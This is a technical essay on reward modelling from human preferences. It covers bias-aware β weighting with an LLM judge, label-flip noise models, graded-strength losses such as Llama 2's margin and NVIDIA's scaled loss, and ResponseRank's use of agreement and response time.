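No people made the choices in these experiments. Horter and colleagues took multiple-choice questions designed to trigger biases and reduced each one to a correct answer and a biased answer. The first dataset, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The second, CogBias, has 30,000 tests of 30 biases and comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping, which they consider a social bias. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Malberg and colleagues chose biases that matter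 for managers' decisions, which are quite unlike comparisons of chatbot answers.

Each question supplied four training pairs, three marking the biased answer as preferred and one marking the correct answer. The reward model and the policy both started from Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. The policy only had to reply A or B. It learned by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The judge was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking for BRU and a small Mistral model for CogBias.

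On CogBias, the untrained model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with the judge's βs raised this to 67.6%, while training with a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or with a random β for each question, lowered it to about 1.7%. Accuracy depended heavily on the share of biased labels. With one biased label for each correct one, accuracy was 82.7% with the judge's βs and 47.9% with β = 1. With five biased labels for each correct one, accuracy with the judge's βs was still 53.5%.

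On BRU, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for the fixed βs. But the test set has only 21 prompts, and the 8.3-point improvement over the untrained model is not statistically significant. Nominally the same formula scored 54.6% in a separate test on BRU, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### How one label can outweigh three

If a question has three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer, and g is the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one, the best fit at β = 1 is g = ln(1/3) = −1.10. Any other fixed β divides this number by β, giving −1.22 at β = 0.9 and −11.0 at β = 0.1. A global β only changes the units of the reward, so the reward model still gives the biased answer the higher reward. GRPO in its usual form also divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers, which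 removes most of the remaining effect of scale.

Now suppose the judge gives the three biased labels a β of 0.1 and the correct one a β of 0.9. The loss for the question is

−3 log σ(−0.1g) − log σ(0.9g),

which is lowest at g = +1.7. Starting from g = 0, each label pushes with half its β, so the biased labels push with a total of 0.15 and the correct one with 0.45. In general, the answer whose labels have the larger total β wins. The method amounts to a weighted vote, and with these weights the biased answer needs more than nine times as many labels to win.

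Horter and colleagues also tried a version on BRU in which β depended only on how likely the question was to trigger a bias. Labels for both answers then shared the same β, and accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with β = 1. The same arithmetic explains this result, because all of the benefit of varying β came from using different values for the two answers.

That difference also means the method no longer models random noise. In a noise model, β is set for each comparison before anyone chooses, so the probabilities of the two choices add up to 100%. With g = 1.7 and the βs above, the formula gives 82% for choosing the correct answer and 46% for choosing the biased one, a total of 128%. The fitted gap is therefore no longer the log-odds of anyone's choice. If 85% of people prefer an answer that the judge considers biased, the reward model will favour the other answer, however many people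 a developer asks. This reweighting may be reasonable, but only if the judge is right.

### Dependence on the judge

The method's gains on CogBias closely follow the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias where the judge identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, the method improved accuracy by over 80 points compared with β = 1. For the four types where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, it improved accuracy by at most one point.

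Accuracy with β = 1 was already below 2%, so a poor judge could hardly have lowered it further. Horter and colleagues nevertheless find it reassuring that the judge did no further damage. The untrained model scored 42.4%, and the trained model probably scored far lower on those four types.

They also added noise to the judge's scores and found that the resulting βs helped more than they harmed on average, even when the judge was right only 57% of the time. This test compared the βs without training new models on them. A slightly higher β for the correct answer isn't enough to outweigh three labels against it, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate a trained model would be.

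The Mistral judge's scores tended to be backwards for some biases, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to detect this and reverse the scores. This correction would be hard to repeat on ordinary preference data, which isn't sorted by type of bias.

Language models can also share the biases they are supposed to detect. Malberg and colleagues built CogBias, tested 20 models with it, and found each of its 30 biases in at least some of them. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons alone can't separate the quality of a text from the judge's bias toward certain kinds of presentation, so a developer needs outside information, such as a few trusted labels. It found a strong preference for long answers in cheap judges and none in frontier ones, which suggests that a better judge would help. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning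 with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that using a biased judge's preferences in place of people's can pull the fitted reward away from what people want.

A developer who trusts the judge could remove the labels it disputes, or flip them. A β near zero is already close to removal, and Horter and colleagues don't compare their method with either option. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested both on four ordinary preference datasets, using GPT-4o as the judge and training Llama 3 8B with DPO. They scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model. Removing disputed labels scored better than flipping them on all four datasets, and better than leaving the data alone on three. On the fourth, HelpSteer2, removal lowered the average score from 6.51 to 5.66. Removing the labels that a majority of six reward models disputed worked better, and improved scores on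 all four datasets.

Another option is to model the bias, which makes it possible to learn from biased choices that a low β would discard. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, inferred rewards from the behaviour of simulated people with systematic biases. Treating the biases as random noise gave very poor results, but knowing the right type of bias was often enough, even when its assumed strength was wrong.

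### Errors that persist however wide the gap

A fixed temperature can't account for slips such as clicking the wrong button, which happen even on the easiest pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them with their 10% of random answers. Their contractors took three to five seconds over the average comparison, so some slips seem likely. If a share ε of answers is random, and half of those happen to be right, the probability of choosing the better response is

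p = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε/2.

With ε = 0.1, the error rate is 16% at a gap of 2 and about 5% at gaps of 8 or more. With β = 0.25 and no random answers, the error rate is 38% at a gap of 2, 12% at 8 and 0.7% at 20.

The two models also respond differently to a label that contradicts the reward model. The table gives the size of the slope of −log p, which is how strongly one label pushes the reward model.

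| Reward gap | Standard loss | β = 0.25 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1.000 | 0.220 | 0.006 |
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.183 | 0.240 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.156 | 0.601 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.094 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.067 | 0.017 |

A low β weakens the effect of every label that contradicts the reward model. Assuming instead that some answers are random leaves most labels nearly at full strength, but a label that contradicts a very large reward difference has almost no effect, because it is probably a mistake. The drawback is that if the reward model learns large reward differences in the wrong direction early in training, the labels that could correct it will also have almost no effect.

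Suppose people answer at random 10% of the time and the developer uses the standard loss. At most 95% of the labels for a pair will then favor the higher-reward response, so the fitted reward gap can't exceed ln 19, or 2.94. A true gap of 1 is fitted as 0.89, while gaps of 4 and 10 become almost indistinguishable, at 2.65 and 2.94.

Researchers who study perception call such slips lapses. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that a lapse rate of 5% lowers the top of the response curve to 97.5%. Fitting the lapse rate along with the curve keeps a few lapses from badly distorting the curve's estimated slope, which corresponds to β here. Another remedy is to include very easy trials, similar to the test questions Liu and colleagues used to monitor annotators.

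### Predicting which labels are flipped

Christiano and colleagues used the same error rate for every comparison. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, a paper published at the AAAI conference in 2026, predict a separate rate for each pair. In their model, a person first forms a preference that follows the Bradley-Terry model, and then something flips the label with probability f:

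p = (1 − f)σ(Δ) + f(1 − σ(Δ)).

This is the formula that Cao and colleagues use for each annotator, with f in place of 1 − η.

A logistic regression predicts f from the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy, and their implied DPO rewards. It uses the average of each quantity over the two responses and the size of the difference between them. Swapping the responses therefore leaves f unchanged, so f can't depend on which one won. The probabilities of the two choices add up to 100%, as a noise model requires.

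Training alternates between the regression and the policy. A label with f = 0.5 has no effect, and one with a higher f pushes the policy towards the rejected response. If the policy gives the recorded choice a probability of 50%, ordinary DPO pushes towards that choice with a strength of 0.5, while the new loss with f = 0.8 pushes away from it with a strength of 0.3.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues flipped labels in two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden. The table shows preference accuracy on test pairs with no added flips. The best alternative is the strongest of four other methods.

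| Model and data | Labels flipped | DPO | Best alternative | Flipping-aware loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

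The Llama model also gave better answers. With 40% of labels flipped, its answers beat the ones it gave before preference training 68.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for ordinary DPO.

These gains are large, but the flips were unusually predictable. Xu and colleagues used a randomly initialised logistic model to compute a flip probability from the same kinds of features, and flipped every pair that scored at least 80%. They made the task harder by restricting the learned regression to the length features. Even so, accuracy on UltraFeedback was no lower with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, which suggests that the regression had learned the pattern. Contractors' mistakes may not follow a pattern that it could learn. With no added flips, the Pythia model's win rate on UltraFeedback was 66.9%, about the same as DPO's 67.0%.

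The method also has to start by assuming that people usually report their preferences correctly. We can't check this from the labels alone, because replacing f with 1 − f and reversing every reward leaves the probability of each label the same. Xu and colleagues' proof that the regression converges assumes that the model already predicts the true preference probabilities.

### The limit of a single label

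*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) drops the features and gives each label its own weight, from 1 for a label the method trusts to 0 for one it reverses. The weight stays at 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. Like the scaling factor in adaptive preference scaling, the weight comes from the model's own reward gaps, but it also depends on which response won.

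They also prove a limit on what any such method can detect. Suppose someone knows the true reward gap Δ between two responses and thinks a flip is as likely as not. After seeing one label, they will still be wrong about whether it was flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|). This is 27% at a gap of 1 and 12% at a gap of 2, so flips are easy to spot only when the gap is large. Having several labels per pair makes other methods possible. For example, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) weights each comparison by how strongly reliable annotators agree.

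Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 10% to 30% of about 20,000 UltraFeedback labels and trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. With 30% flipped, the model trained with their method won 55.1% of comparisons against a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. A model trained with ordinary DPO on the flipped labels won only 34.5%. But the method reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped labels. A model trained with PLC-DPO, a rival method, won 54.0% even though PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped labels. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped. Much of the gain may therefore come from trusting all the labels a little less rather than from finding the wrong ones.

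### Overruling people's choices

Horter and colleagues worry that their method could be paternalistic, since it lets a language model decide what people truly prefer despite their explicit feedback. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally.

This is convincing for the Linda problem, where probability theory settles the answer, but less so for loss aversion, which is also in CogBias. Someone who minds losing 100 euros more than they would enjoy winning 100 has made no error in arithmetic, and may feel the same way after thinking it over. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the source of the BRU questions, argues against trying to remove every bias, because some are useful shortcuts. The formula also lowers β whenever the judge's score is high, whether or not psychologists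 have documented the bias. On ordinary preference data, the judge would be scoring choices about politics, tone and medical advice.

Horter and colleagues also assume that people have true preferences underneath the bias. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reviews evidence that people often construct a preference on the spot. For example, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". If someone has no settled preference between two responses, the judge has no true preference to recover and is choosing for them.

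In one of the paper's datasets, leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on whether a prompt was harmful. The paper recommends asking annotators the same question in different words and checking whether their answers agree. A developer could then lower β for choices that change with the wording.

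## Graded labels: Llama 2's margin and NVIDIA's scaled loss

Developers can also ask annotators how much better the chosen response is. In the earlier example, annotators who notice the dangerous dose can call the correct answer much better, and those who prefer the email without a spelling mistake can call it slightly better. These grades are recorded as a number, the strength label m, which is usually 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Its effect on the reward depends on where m appears in the loss.

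### Adding, weighting and multiplying

The margin loss puts the label inside the logistic function:

−log σ(Δ − m).

A gap of m now has the same loss as a gap of zero under the standard loss. Suppose a share p of people prefer A to B and the margin belongs to the pair, so that the predicted probability for A is σ(Δ − m). The best fit makes this equal to p, which gives

Δ = m + ln(p/(1 − p)).

The scaled loss, −m log σ(Δ), multiplies the loss by the label. This makes the gradient m times as large whichever response is preferred, so the gradients still cancel on average when the gap equals the log-odds. A third option uses the label as a temperature, −log σ(Δ/m), which makes the fitted gap m times the log-odds. The table gives the fitted gaps for a pair where 90% of people prefer A.

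| Strength label | Margin loss | Scaled loss | Label as temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 4.20 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 2.20 | 6.59 |

The last column gives the clearest preferences the highest temperature, as adaptive preference scaling does with τ.

The margin column is slightly idealised. In practice, developers subtract the margin from the gap in favour of whichever response each labeller chose, so the dissenters' labels carry a margin too. If everyone gives the same grade, the gaps at 90% agreement are 3.10, 4.08 and 5.08, about 0.1 lower than in the column. The difference is larger for contested pairs: at 60% with m = 1, the gap is 0.73 instead of 1.41. At an even split, the gap is zero whatever the margin.

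With a margin, the reward gap also no longer equals the log-odds of preference. A gap of 5.20 implies a preference of 99.5% when the true share is 90%. Subtracting the margin would correct this, but the margin depends on a human grade, and the new responses that the reward model scores during reinforcement learning have not been graded.

The scaled loss changes the fitted gaps when pairs share parameters. Suppose the network can't distinguish two kinds of pair, so it gives both the same gap. The better response wins 95% of the time in pairs graded 3 and 60% of the time in pairs graded 1. With equal numbers of each, the standard loss averages the win rates to 77.5% and fits a gap of 1.24. The scaled loss counts each pair graded 3 three times, which raises the average to 86% and the gap to 1.84.

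People who prefer different responses can also give different grades. If nine people call A slightly better and one calls B much better, the scaled loss counts nine votes for A and three for B, and the reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.10. This is a weighted vote, like the method of Horter and colleagues, except that the voters choose the weights.

Under all of these rules, the spelling mistake (99% agreement, m = 1) still has a wider reward gap than the dangerous dose (60% agreement, m = 3). The scaled loss leaves the standard gaps of 4.60 and 0.41 unchanged if everyone who judges a pair gives it the same grade. Using the label as a temperature gives 4.60 and 1.22, and the margin loss in its practical form gives 5.59 and 2.32, so both bring the two gaps closer together.

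### Llama 2's margin, and why Llama 3 dropped it

The margin loss for reward models comes from Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Annotators chose between two responses and then rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons this way. For the helpfulness reward model, it tried small margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four grades, and large ones of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows preference accuracy by grade.

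| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Either margin raises average accuracy by about half a percentage point, with most of the improvement on the clearest pairs. The team held out 1,000 pairs from each weekly batch of labels. Even if the test used all 14 batches, each average would have a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so the overall gain is barely larger than the error. Testing the models on the same pairs does cancel part of that error.

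The margin also split the rewards on the test set into two clusters, and the large margin split them more sharply. Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift in rewards and recommended more work on calibration.

A year later, Meta removed the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but doesn't say why the improvements shrank. One possible reason is that annotators tend to agree more when the preference is stronger. Even without a margin, the Llama 2 reward model was right on 79% of the pairs where annotators graded one response significantly better, and on only 55% of the near-ties. With enough data, training with the standard loss can widen the reward gap for the kinds of pairs where one response nearly always wins, so a margin adds less. Another possible reason is that the chatbots improved.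 During the Llama 2 project, the share of "negligibly better or unsure" labels, whose margin is zero, rose sharply.

Meta continued to collect four grades for Llama 3. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta merged the top two grades in training and discarded pairs with the other two. According to Lambert, most developers simply reduce the grades to a winner and a loser.

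### NVIDIA's scaled loss

The most direct comparison of the standard, margin and scaled losses comes from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the scaled loss along with a dataset of 7,118 graded pairs, 6,766 of them for training. Three to five annotators rated each pair with a whole number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They couldn't choose zero, because the team wanted them to look for small differences, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

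NVIDIA's researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. They repeated the comparison starting from a regression model already trained to predict the helpfulness rating that annotators gave each response separately. The regression model alone scored 93.0.

| Starting point | Standard loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
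|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Regression model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Only the scaled loss improved on the regression model. The standard and margin losses tied overall, but their scores differed widely in some categories. Trained from scratch, the model with the margin loss scored higher on safety than the one with the standard loss (94.6 against 90.5) and lower on reasoning (94.8 against 97.9).

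These differences are small given how the team measured them. A score of 92% on 2,985 pairs has a sampling error of about half a point. For each loss, the team tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of each model and reported the one that scored highest on RewardBench. All three losses had the same chance to benefit from this, but choosing models by their test scores makes a one-point lead less convincing. The team later removed the few training prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, which lowered the best result from 93.7 to 93.3. It then reached 94.1 by extrapolating the change in weights from the regression model to the scaled one. The resulting model ranked first among more than 140 in October 2024.

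Wang and colleagues explain the advantage of the scaled loss by comparing the sizes of the two losses. When the reward gap is 1 and the label is 3, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They worry that such a high loss on a correctly ranked pair could push the model away from its correct prediction. But the slopes of the losses are more informative than their sizes. The margin loss always pushes the gap wider, so on that pair it can only reinforce the ranking.

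| Reward gap | Strength label | Standard loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| −3 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

At a gap of 1, the margin and scaled losses have gradients of about the same size. At a gap of 3, the margin loss's gradient is still half its maximum, even though the model has already ranked the pair correctly. The scaled loss instead gives more weight to strong preferences that the model ranks wrongly, which plausibly improves accuracy. Wang and colleagues also expect it to be less sensitive to label errors, because annotators make most of their mistakes on slight preferences, which have the lowest weight. The low accuracy on Llama 2's near-ties is consistent with annotators making more mistakes on such pairs.

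The advantage almost vanished when the team applied the same three losses to DPO. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, the policies scored 52.8 with the standard loss, 52.6 with the margin and 52.9 with the scaled loss. Each score had an uncertainty of nearly three points either way.

### Filtering out the disagreement

Before training, the team kept the three most similar labels for each pair and averaged them, rounding to the nearest whole number. They removed the 10% of tasks whose three labels spanned more than two points, and another 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero.

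They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels. Keeping the three most similar labels and removing the wide spreads raised it to 0.843, and then removing the zeros raised it to 0.878.

Selecting similar labels raises agreement however people answer, so the final figure is weaker evidence of reliable data than Wang and colleagues take it to be. If five annotators clicked on the six grades at random, at least three would land on the same side, where no two grades differ by more than two points, so every response pair would pass the spread test. The three most similar labels would have a kappa of about 0.89, higher than the final figure. Real annotators did much better than random clicking, and many tasks may have had fewer than five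 labels, but the raw 0.489 is still more informative.

The filter also changes what the standard loss learns. In every surviving pair, the three labels agree on the winner. Labels on opposite sides can pass the spread test only if they are −1 and 1, and a mix of three such labels averages a third of a point either way, which rounds to zero. A pair with exactly three annotators therefore survives only if all three prefer the same response. If each annotator independently prefers A with probability p, the odds among surviving labels are p³ to (1 − p)³. This triples the log-odds, so a 70% preference looks like one of about 93%.

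Tripling every pair's log-odds mostly changes the units of the reward. But the filter removes 63% of the pairs with a 70% preference and only 27% of those with a 90% preference, which gives the clear pairs more influence, much as the scaled loss does. The filter also leaves developers little data for estimating noise, because it drops the contested pairs and merges the labels for each remaining pair into one.

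The filter improved accuracy on RewardBench. Removing the spread test lowered the best model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the annotations instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3. But RewardBench pairs have a clear intended winner, so the score doesn't measure whether a model has become overconfident about questions people disagree on.

### Whether people mean the same thing by "much better"

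One objection to graded labels is that people use scales differently. If two annotators have equally strong preferences but one says "much better" and the other says "slightly better", the scaled loss gives the first one's label three times the weight, and the margin loss uses a margin two units larger.

The agreement figures don't show how serious this is. The raw kappa of 0.489 combines disagreements about which response is better with disagreements about how much better it is. Filtering removes the first kind, and that alone accounts for nearly all of the final figure. If annotators always agreed on the better response but chose between strengths 1, 2 and 3 at random, kappa would still be 0.86, because it penalizes a disagreement between 1 and 3 far less than one between −3 and 3. The published 0.878 is barely higher, so it is very weak evidence that annotators share a scale of strength.

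The averaged grades also had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. But the same annotators gave the grades and the ratings, so someone who exaggerates could exaggerate in both.

NVIDIA tried to give all annotators the same scale. It told them to choose "slightly better" only if the responses were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well, and "much better" if one was correct and the other wasn't. This ties the grade to the kind of error, as required in the dangerous dose example. The scale is still coarse, because major differences in readability and formatting also counted as "much better".

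*ResponseRank* avoids the numbers by using only the order of the preference strengths. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the margin and scaled losses don't model how people assign grades, so developers have to guess the numbers and retune them whenever the scale changes. They instead propose ordinal regression, in which the model learns from the data the thresholds that divide possible reward gaps into grades.

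Suppose a six-grade scale without ties has thresholds at −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3. At a gap of 2, the model predicts "much better" with a probability of 27%, "better" with 35% and "slightly better" with 26%. These add up to 88%, or σ(2), which is the Bradley-Terry probability with a noise scale of one. If every annotator chooses "slightly better", the graded loss is lowest at a gap of 0.75, halfway between the thresholds at 0 and 1.5, whereas the standard loss would keep widening the gap.

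Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the limit can fail without regularisation. Once every training pair falls between the right thresholds, the rewards and thresholds can grow together without bound. Their models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time, and matched or beat models trained with the margin and scaled losses on several benchmarks. But all annotators share the same thresholds, so correcting for personal scales would require separate thresholds for each annotator and enough labels to estimate them.

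### Grades as probabilities

Soft targets turn each grade into a probability that the model is trained to predict. If the target for "slightly better" is 75%, the loss for a single label with that grade is −0.75 log σ(Δ) − 0.25 log σ(−Δ), which is lowest at a finite reward gap Δ of ln 3, or about 1.10.

Liu, Pan and colleagues justify this by assuming that the average of people's graded answers equals the share who prefer the response. If 80% of people prefer A, then 80% of yes-or-no labels are 1 and the rest are 0. If annotators can also call a tie, scored 0.5, then 60% of labels could be 1 and 40% could be 0.5. Both sets average 0.8, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06, so each label gives a more precise estimate of that average. In their experiments, finer scales produced more accurate reward models.

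They assume that a grade estimates how many other people would agree, and suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would. An annotator who reads the phrase in its ordinary sense would break this assumption. Nearly everyone prefers the email without the spelling mistake, but nearly everyone might call it only slightly better. The soft target would then give a reward gap of about 1.1 instead of 4.6. The smaller gap is a poor estimate of agreement, but arguably a better measure of how much people care.

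*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO; Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) makes the target depend on a measured difference in quality. Kim, Seo and colleagues argue that a plain winner label encourages overfitting because it sets the target at 100%. They use σ(γm) instead, where m is the difference between two quality scores. The factor γ, which they call the rationality coefficient, plays the role of β for someone whose true rewards are the scores. With γ = 1/3, scores of 10 and 1 give a target of 95%, and scores of 10 and 7 give 73%. The reward gap that minimizes the loss for a single label is γm, which is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second.

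The scores came from GPT-4's ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset and from readers' votes on Reddit answers. On RewardBench, a 2-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback improved from 63.6 to 65.7, and a 7-billion-parameter one improved from 73.3 to 74.6, although the larger model got worse at reasoning. When the method was applied to DPO, the average mismatch between predicted and observed preference rates fell from 0.198 to 0.097 for the 7-billion-parameter policy.

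Kim and colleagues also tried dropping the close pairs and training on the rest with ordinary DPO. With the noisy Reddit votes, this raised the score on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored out of 10, from 6.49 to as much as 7.08, compared with 7.23 for MMPO. So most of MMPO's gain there came from no longer treating close votes as certain. On UltraFeedback, dropping pairs lowered the score from 7.40 to about 7, and softening every target by the same amount lowered it to 7.12. MMPO raised it to 7.53, so the differences between pairs did matter there.

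### Margins that the model computes

Grading takes annotators time, so several teams have tried to set the margin without grades. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, based it on the reward model's own confidence. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) based it on an estimate of each preference's strength. This margin helped only slightly when the training data consisted of strong preferences, whose reward gaps were already wide, and more clearly when applied to all the data.

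*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to judge chatbots that play fictional characters. Expert labels for this task are expensive, and the quality gap varies widely from pair to pair. The reward model can still generate text, so it also provides a language-modelling loss for each response. The Act-Adaptive Margin is this loss on the rejected response minus the loss on the preferred one, so it is large when the model assigns the preferred response a much higher probability. Unlike the scaling factor τ of Hong and colleagues, this margin uses information beyond the reward gap. As written, the formula sums over words, so a long rejected response gets a large margin whatever its quality.

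Accuracy at judging whether a reply fits the character's knowledge rose from 56.5% with the standard loss to 65.0% with the margin. It reached 68.6% when the model also trained on writing the preferred responses, and 69.4% with extra data that the model had selected. The gains were smaller on general tasks. A model trained with the standard loss scored 87.4 on RewardBench, one with margins from GPT-4o scored 88.2, and one with the adaptive margin scored 90.5. The corresponding scores on JudgeBench, a harder test, were 66.8, 66.2 and 68.1.

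In *APLOT*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) do the opposite and give the largest margins to the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. They argue that the standard loss overfits easy pairs and separates similar responses too little. They assign a cost to each pairing of a preferred and a rejected response in a training batch, and this cost is higher if the two texts are similar or the reward gap between them is small. Optimal transport, a method for matching two sets at the lowest total cost, then sets the weights on these costs, and the weighted sum is the margin. No cost exceeds 1, so the margins stay small.

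With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, APLOT scored 74.1 on RewardBench, against 64.5 for the standard loss and 66.1 for a margin of 1 on every pair. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a different dataset, it scored 92.1, against 91.8 for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. Li, Feng and colleagues took the comparison scores in both tests from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain some of both gains. When they gave 20% of the training pairs wrong labels, APLOT averaged 76.2% on three test sets, compared with 72.4% for the standard loss and 74.0% for the constant margin.

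Llama 2's margin grows with the strength of the preference, and APLOT's grows as two responses become harder to distinguish. If margins helped by conveying the strength of each preference, at least one of these should make results worse. But both helped in their own tests, and in APLOT's comparisons even a constant margin, which contains no information about the pair, beat the standard loss on RewardBench. At least part of the benefit may therefore come from the larger gradient that any positive margin gives to pairs the model already ranks correctly. At a reward gap of 2, a margin of 1 raises the size of the gradient with respect to the gap from 0.12 to 0.27.

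## Strength inferred from agreement and response time

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann et al., December 2025) infers preference strength from graded labels and other signals, such as annotator agreement and response time. It uses these signals only to rank comparisons from strongest to weakest, so developers don't have to decide how many units of reward correspond to one grade or one second.

### Why the size of a preference matters

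Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of an AI system choosing between a safe action that always has a mediocre outcome and a risky one that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the risky action has a 95% chance of a good outcome, and the rewards are 0 for the mediocre outcome and 1 for the good one. If the catastrophe has a reward of −10, the risky action is worth 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 on average, so the system should take it. If the catastrophe has a reward of −30, the risky action is worth −0.55 on average, so the system should take the safe one. The three outcomes are ranked the same way in both cases, so the ranking alone isn't enough to determine which action is better.

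Preference strength can also help a model rank responses correctly. If people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C, even if nobody has compared B with C.

### Ranking comparisons instead of responses

The first step is to group comparisons so that, within each group, a given signal indicates roughly the same strength of preference. One annotator may take ten seconds over an easy choice and another forty, so a developer using response times would put each annotator's comparisons in a separate group. Groups could also be defined by text length or labelling session. Within a group, the signal only has to rise or fall consistently with strength.

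The second step is to write each comparison with the preferred response first and sort the group by the signal, with the fastest choices at the top. The third is to add an anchor, an artificial item whose score is always zero, at the bottom of the list.

The last step fits the reward model to these lists with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The first item is chosen with a probability proportional to e raised to its score, then the second is chosen from the remaining items in the same way, and so on. Here the items are comparisons and their scores are their reward gaps. The anchor comes last in every list, so the reward model does best when all the gaps are positive, meaning it scores every preferred response above the rejected one.

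The paper illustrates this with four comparisons. The last column below adds the probability that each one comes next, given those already placed.

| Comparison | Response time | Reward gap | Probability of coming next |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ preferred to b₁ | 1.2 s | 1.7 | 41% |
| a₂ preferred to b₂ | 1.7 s | 1.0 | 35% |
| b₃ preferred to a₃ | 1.7 s | 0.9 | 48% |
| b₄ preferred to a₄ | 2.3 s | 0.5 | 62% |
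| Anchor | none | 0 | 100% |

For the first row, the probability is e^1.7 divided by the sum of the exponentials of all five scores, or 5.47/13.30. Multiplying the column gives the whole ranking a probability of 4.3% and a loss of 3.15. If the reward model had assigned the same four gaps in the opposite order, with 0.5 for the fastest choice and 1.7 for the slowest, the probability would be 0.65% and the loss 5.03. The standard loss comes to 1.30 in both cases, because it adds up the four pairs separately and ignores which of them has the widest gap. (The two middle comparisons tie at 1.7 seconds. In practice the method puts tied comparisons in different lists.)

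If a group contains only one comparison, the list is that comparison followed by the anchor. This order has probability e^Δ/(e^Δ + 1) = σ(Δ), so the loss is −log σ(Δ), the standard loss. Developers can therefore mix in labels that have no strength signal by giving each one its own group.

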